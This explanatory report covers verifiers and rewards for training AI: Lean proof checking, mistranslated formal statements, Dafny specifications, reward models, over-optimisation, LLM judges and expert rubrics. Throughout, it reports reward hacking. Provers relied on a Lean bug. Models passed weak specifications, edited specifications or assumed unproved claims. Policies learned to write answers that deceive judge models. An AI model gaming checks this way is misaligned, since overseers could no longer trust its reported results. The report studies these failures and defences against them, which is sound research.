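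By October, Lean came with five kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory has none. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of mathlib in about 100 seconds. Bugs in the compiler could still undermine it, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language, Rust.

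The software around the kernel needs the same care. In older versions of Lean, a tactic called `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three claimed proofs that depended on this bug, all by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with Lean's verdicts as its reward. A verifier also has to close simpler loopholes by rejecting answers that rely on `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, or on an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

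In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This is reassuring about deliberate cheating, but training rewards an accidental exploit just as much as a deliberate one.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a flawed Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

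The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and a model trained to prove it would fail every time.

Other mistakes make a theorem far too easy to prove. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never be true. Such a theorem is *vacuous*, because any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

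Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a formula copied faithfully from a textbook. Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so that every calculation has an answer.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for these problems and ran them on five widely used benchmarks, including modified copies, for a total of about 10,000 problems. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division whose denominator could be zero, and many are harmless. In 398 cases, the programs produced a machine-checkable proof that the statement was vacuous or impossible to prove.

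Neither number is an error rate, since the same problem can appear in several copies. The proven cases are also unevenly spread. ProverBench, with 325 problems, accounts for 208 of them, and its files contained 199 unsafe axioms. FormalMath, with 5,560 problems, accounts for only 141 proven cases. But the audit would have missed many mistranslations, because the programs could not detect a sensible statement that differs from the original problem.

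These defects distort scores in both directions. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, and one AI prover then solved three of them and another solved two. On a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, provers' scores fell because some of the original statements had been too weak.

A weak statement can also lead to a false claim of discovery. Problem 124, from a list of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, was mistranslated into a weaker version than he intended. Nobody noticed until Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, found a trivial proof of the weaker version, which appeared to solve the original problem.

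### How faithfully models translate

People cannot translate statements into formal language by hand as fast as AI systems now prove them, so models do much of this *formalisation*. Measuring how well they do it is difficult because someone or something trusted must judge what each statement means.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether models could at least spot bad translations. They collected 92 problems with known errors or corrections and asked models to check each for six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. It detected missing assumptions and mismatched definitions better than changes to the main claim. A model with this accuracy can narrow down what an expert needs to read, but it cannot replace the expert.

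*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured translation directly, using programs instead of theorems. Models translated 400 short Python programs into TLA+, a language that describes a program as a series of states. The researchers compared the states in the models' translations with those in translations that people had corrected over two months. With worked examples in the prompt, the best model produced a runnable translation for 66% of the programs within three tries, and the best average match between states was 50%. Rewriting the Python code to look more like TLA+ raised the match to 69% but made fewer translations runnable. The models tested are well behind today's best, so the figures probably understate what is now possible.

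Some evidence comes from systems that formalise an answer and then try to prove it. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. If the proofs were valid, most of the errors must have come from formalising the answers.

The difficulty grows with the number of definitions a statement needs. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what mathlib provides. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blogger had met no one who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the classification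 would probably be false and so impossible to prove. A working proof would not reveal that a statement is too weak, because a weak statement can still be proved.

### From AlphaProof to the proofs of 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made Lean famous as a training signal. A model translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Mistranslations did little damage during training because AlphaProof could still practice on the altered problems, and Lean's kernel could still check its proofs correctly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs had to answer the exact questions set, so people translated those problems by hand. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to a timeline from Lean, AlphaProof's successor,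 AlphaProof Nexus, had proved nine of Erdős's problems by May 2026.

Later in 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and the debate shifted from whether the proofs were valid to what exactly they proved. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

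OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They distinguish between finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem and translating a whole argument faithfully. A model can do the first by changing or replacing steps that don't work, so its success doesn't show whether the written argument is sound.

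The objection matters to readers who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods. It does not undermine the theorem, which needs only a correct formal statement and one valid proof. The researchers also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this limit applies to the hardest cases and doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully.

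The most thorough examination of a formal statement so far concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI produced a Lean proof that the pure form of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, and approached a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics chairs the committee, according to the institute's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

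The computer had already checked that the proof was valid. While the work was under way, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee had to decide whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the informal account. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. They also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on, a problem no proof assistant could have detected.

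In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche. Mathlib already had a short statement of the hypothesis, so they had much less to interpret than in the Yang–Mills case.

### Specifications for programs

The same methods can prove that a program is correct. The programmer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input, not just those in a test suite.

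*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program searches a list `a` for a value `x` and returns a position `i`. Its specification has three lines. The first requires the returned position to be within the list or just past its end, which means "not found". The second, `ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x`, requires that a returned position within the list holds `x`. The third requires that `x` does not appear before the returned position. Without the third line, a program that always answers "not found" would pass.

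Dafny turns a program and its specification into a set of logical claims and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually needs hints, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. Writing these hints is most of the work, and models can now do much of it.

As in mathematics, a verifier can accept wrong answers when the specification is weak. Tan trained a model to write Dafny programs, and the share that passed verification rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the gain came from programs that satisfied a loose specification without doing the task. After Tan removed the tasks that allowed this and let the model revise its work using the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain was smaller but better reflected how often the programs did the task.

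A model can also cheat by editing the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues compare the submitted specification with the original and search for unproved assumptions. They set the rewards so that cheating never pays:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
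| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Claims assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

Partial credit depends on how many of the required claims the model proves, so attempts that all fail can still receive different scores. Training with partial credit raised the model's success rate on DafnyBench, a collection of programs that people wrote and verified, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The same training with only pass/fail rewards reached 71.0%.

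Ma and colleagues also used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each paired with a small Python program that describes the behaviour a bug fix should produce. The trained model wrote verified versions of these programs for every held-out task. When it also had to fix the real software, only 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests. Some of those tests may have been faulty, as OpenAI's audit suggests, but a proof about a simplified program also doesn't guarantee anything about the real one.

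One way to check a specification is to test it, as programmers test code. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to read a requirement in plain English and write examples that a correct specification should allow or forbid. The examples caught many wrong specifications by students, who had misstated "Only students can be enrolled in courses" in 161 different ways. The most common wrong specification forbade all professors from enrolling. It passed two of GPT-5's examples because neither included a professor who was also a student.

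## How are reward models built from human judgements?

A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Test suites and proof assistants can't check whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. After training on a limited number of these judgements, the model can score any answer, and a training program can use it millions of times.

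### From choices to scores

Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people choose the better answer in each pair. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the answer's score, instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it to give the chosen answer in each pair the higher score.

If people gave marks out of ten instead, two people might give different marks to something they thought equally good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

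To get from choices to scores, reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If a reward model gives one summary 1.2 and another 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

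Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to the other):

| Difference in scores | Predicted chance that a person chooses the higher-scoring answer | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 if they pick the lower-scoring one, so the first choice changes the model much less than the second.

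Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%, so a reward model has no natural zero and no pass mark. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But a reward model has a false-acceptance rate only once someone picks a threshold, so developers usually report how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred.

The formula also assumes that a single number can capture quality. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices.

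### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed.

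The method also worked for tasks with no true score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment.

People kept labelling new clips while the system was learning. When the researchers collected labels only at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the system learned to get high reward without doing the rest.

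Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling, in a three-stage process:

1. The contractors demonstrated good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the data contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.
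3. The policy trained against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. A KL penalty kept it close to the model from the first stage.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap, and shuffling them together as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgements they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. They therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Because the contractors disagreed so often, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual contractor's choice at most about 84% of the time.

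The reward model provided a score for work that no program could check. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to grade automatically, made up about 18%. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues point out that the training reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

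### Scoring each step

A single score for a long answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason to score intermediate steps. A *process reward model* scores these steps, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the final result.

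The best-known set of human labels for solution steps is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. People marked each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. This work is slow and hard to do accurately, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong.

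*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the people with sampling. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. Suppose a model is calculating 17 × 24 and makes a mistake in the third step:

| Step | Continuations that reach 408, out of eight |
|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 7 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 8 |
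| 17 × 4 = 78 | 1 |

The drop from eight successful continuations to one shows that the step is wrong. The step's label can be either the share of continuations that succeed, here one in eight, or whether any of them succeeds. Under the second rule, this wrong step would be labelled good because one continuation happened to correct it.

Sampling measures whether a model can still reach the answer from a given step, not whether the step is valid. A correct step in a difficult proof may get a low score because the model can't complete the proof. The method also requires a known final answer, so it can make an existing verifier more detailed but cannot create one for a domain that has none.

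Process reward models can also reward style over logic. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against one such model. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Another system avoided such problems by using the process reward model only when every attempt at a question had failed and the policy could learn nothing from pass/fail verdicts.

### When the score rises and quality falls

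The central weakness of reward models is *over-optimisation*. As a policy trains against a reward model, its score keeps rising, but the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. To measure overoptimization, they then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

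They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far the policy had moved from where it started, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
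- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only to show the shape, best-of-n gives:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.20 |

Quality peaks at a distance of d = 2.5. At d = 5, all the improvement is gone, although the proxy's score has kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

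Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mostly to answers unlike any the proxy has seen. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not produce the fall. Picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so quality rises more slowly than the score. But if the errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, quality would still keep rising.

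Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the quality the policy could reach at a given distance. Using reward models only near the end of training, as DeepSeek did, limits the damage in a similar way.

The experiment used a model as its gold standard, so it could not measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for policies capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

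### How general is the curve?

The same pattern has appeared in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used medical rubrics as the reward. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

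A flawed score doesn't always lead to a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Picking the highest-scoring answer then does no harm, because the ranking is still correct. Other kinds of error can make quality fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

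Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best possible improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

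They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

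The trend held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels. But they used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning instead of training policies, and they didn't use human labels.

### Judges that reason before they answer

A judge model can give a written verdict instead of a single number. Some judges give the verdict immediately, while others first write out their reasoning. Reasoning helps on fixed tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether it improves training.

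In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with judges that mark answers from 0 to 9. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before giving a mark. Smaller judges first learned to imitate its reasoning and marks, then were trained by RLVR, using GRPO, with the gold judge's mark as the reference answer. The reward was 1 − (error)² ÷ 81, so a mark of 6 where the gold judge gave 8 earned 0.95. An invalid mark earned −1.

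Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar curve, and their gold scores eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, but the researchers read the outputs and found that these policies had learned to write answers that deceive judge models, including the gold judge. One policy with only 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. This deception is close to the manipulation that Gao and colleagues had warned about. It also exposes a weakness in their design, because gold scores fall only if the gold model isn't fooled by the same answers as the proxy.

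In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which judges train better policies. Their gold model was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories and matched those votes 79% of the time, and smaller judges were then trained on its choices. At every size, reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices more often than answer-only judges did. But answer-only judges produced better policies, as scored by the gold model, in seven of eight settings, and in five of those seven the difference was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

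Even among reasoning judges, accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy the judge would train. A judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time.

In both experiments, the winning judges worked like the gold model, which reasoned in Liu's experiment but not in Raychev's. Part of each result may therefore come from the judges sharing the gold model's preferences. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and when they had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the answer-only policies in just 42 of 80 cases. High-scoring policies could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

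Reasoning judges are also expensive. Liu and colleagues needed as many computers to run the judge as to train the policy.

### How often judges are wrong

Most published error rates are for judges from 2024 and 2025, so they may overstate the errors of current models. The most striking errors involve responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi report how often several judges accepted responses that consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase:

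| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Extra training on incomplete answers labelled as wrong cut the error rate to 0.1%, but this was measured on fixed responses, not while a policy was training against the judge. A later section covers what happens when a policy discovers such errors.

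Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, but some reject too many correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.59.

A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. For one judge working without reference answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them became stronger, presumably because their mistakes were harder to spot. The same judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge that looks accurate before training may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

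Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes, and more sophisticated ways of combining their verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap.

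## How do experts write grading rubrics, and how do rubrics become rewards?

A reward model scores an answer without giving reasons, so if a medical answer gets 1.2, nobody can tell whether it lost marks for a factual error or for its tone. With a rubric, a judge model gives a separate verdict on each criterion the experts wrote, such as "advises the user to call an ambulance", and these verdicts show where the answer lost marks.

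### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. According to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, it contains 5,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, who wrote 48,562 grading criteria. The model being tested answers the user's last message in each conversation, and each conversation has its own rubric for grading that answer.

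The physicians also set each criterion's weight, from −10 to 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*: one criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. They used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. Among the HealthBench questions they selected, a typical question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria had negative weights.

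*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark with criteria derived from clinical guidelines, argues that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for its weights and no formal link to medical evidence. Two physicians may both assign a weight of 7 but mean different levels of importance.

Writing a new rubric for every prompt also takes a lot of expert time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench's criteria by meaning and, with experts reviewing the groups, condensed them into 29 general criteria that developers can reuse.

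### PaperBench

Some tasks are too large to grade with a dozen criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. An expert needs several days or more to replicate one paper, and tens of hours to grade an attempt.

OpenAI's team wrote each paper's rubric with one of that paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They started with the paper's main contributions and kept splitting them into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced a tree of requirements for each paper and 8,316 pass/fail items in total. Some items test whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. An agent that writes good code but fails to run it therefore gets partial credit.

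The team weighted each requirement by its importance, not its difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. If one contribution has a weight of 3 and scores 0.5, and another has a weight of 1 and scores 1, their parent scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 0.625.

To test judge models, people graded attempts at five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with them on 83% of items and cost about $66 per attempt. A larger model, o1, reached 84% but cost $830, while GPT-4o-mini cost $8 and reached only 63%. Even $66 is expensive for training, because one step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training needed 512 verdicts, which would cost about $34,000 at that price.

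One version of PaperBench grades only the code, without running it. This cuts the grading cost to about $10, but o1's scores on this version and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated (0.48).

### From points to a reward

HealthBench calculates an answer's score like this:

score = points for every criterion the answer meets ÷ total of the positive points

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes. Suppose a user writes, "I forgot my warfarin last night. What should I do?" The table shows how an invented rubric, which borrows only its last criterion from HealthBench, would grade four answers:

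| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling the clinic that manages the warfarin | +10 | Met | Met | – | – |
| Asks when the dose was due | +6 | Met | Met | – | – |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | – | Met | – | – |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | – | Met | Met | – |
| **Points earned** | | 16 | 12 | −8 | 0 |
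| **Score (points ÷ 20)** | | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.15 | +0.73 | −1.36 | −0.52 |

The score can serve directly as the reward. GRPO compares it with the group's average, 0.25, exactly as it does with pass/fail verdicts.

The choice of formula can affect training. The grading toolkit in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) raises negative scores to 0. Answers C and D would then tie, and training would treat dangerous advice the same as a blank reply. Another formula adds points for each mistake avoided and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. The blank reply then earns 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29, but the advantages stay the same as in the table because the formula only shifts and rescales the scores.

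A more serious problem is that training makes Answer B more likely, because its good points outweigh the penalty for its dangerous advice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by marking some criteria as essential and setting the reward to zero if an answer failed any of them. They also used a program to check any criterion that a fixed rule could settle, which reduced false acceptances. Models wrote their rubrics, which were for questions about images. A later section covers rubrics written by models.

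### Training with a rubric from experts at a financial firm

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to get a lot of use out of a small amount of expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where an AI system may need to turn a customer's question into a good search query. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades.

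The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria. A rewrite should keep the question's meaning (weight 0.35), keep its names and numbers (0.25), add specific search terms (0.25) and be cleanly written (0.15). A judge model scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how well the search worked.

| Reward | Groups of eight rewrites with differing rewards | Searches with the answer in the top three results |
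|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% |
| Pass/fail search result | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

With pass/fail rewards, the samples in nearly every group tied, so GRPO had little to learn from, and the trained model did worse than using the original question unchanged. Grading the search results broke most of the ties that the rubric reward would break, but did not improve on the original question. Only the rubric reward improved on it, by about two percentage points, so the content of the criteria seems to have mattered as well as the partial credit.

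The model was trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, so the experiment does not show that the rubric helps with financial documents.

### How often judges and experts agree

A rubric is only useful as a verifier if the judge applies it as an expert would. OpenAI tested this for HealthBench by having physicians grade answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

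OpenAI compared the judge with the physicians using *macro-F1*. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met". Because the physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, a judge that always chose "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

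GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians. The physicians scored 0.681 against each other, so the judge agreed with a physician about as often as another physician would. But the test covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, and the judge may be better or worse at applying the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

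Physicians disagree elsewhere too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were most likely to disagree about borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of its variation.

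### When the judge misapplies a criterion

Gupta and Joshi distinguish wrong verdicts from badly specified criteria. In the warfarin example, a judge gives a wrong verdict if it credits answer A with listing signs of bleeding when the answer only mentions bleeding in passing. If the physician had forgotten the criterion about double doses, the criteria would be badly specified, and even a perfect judge would give answer B full marks.

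*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, summarised by Gupta and Joshi) measured the two errors separately. The researchers, from Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The rubrics came from a model-written collection. A panel of three leading models rechecked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training.

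Before training, the judges compared with the panel like this:

| Judge | Subject | Same verdict as the panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

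The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so these are shares of all verdicts. On medicine, false positives make up 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts. Its actual false-positive rate must be higher, because that rate counts only the criteria that answers failed to meet.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria the judge had started to credit since the last check. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medicine, and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science. These percentages are shares of the new credits, not of the total reward.

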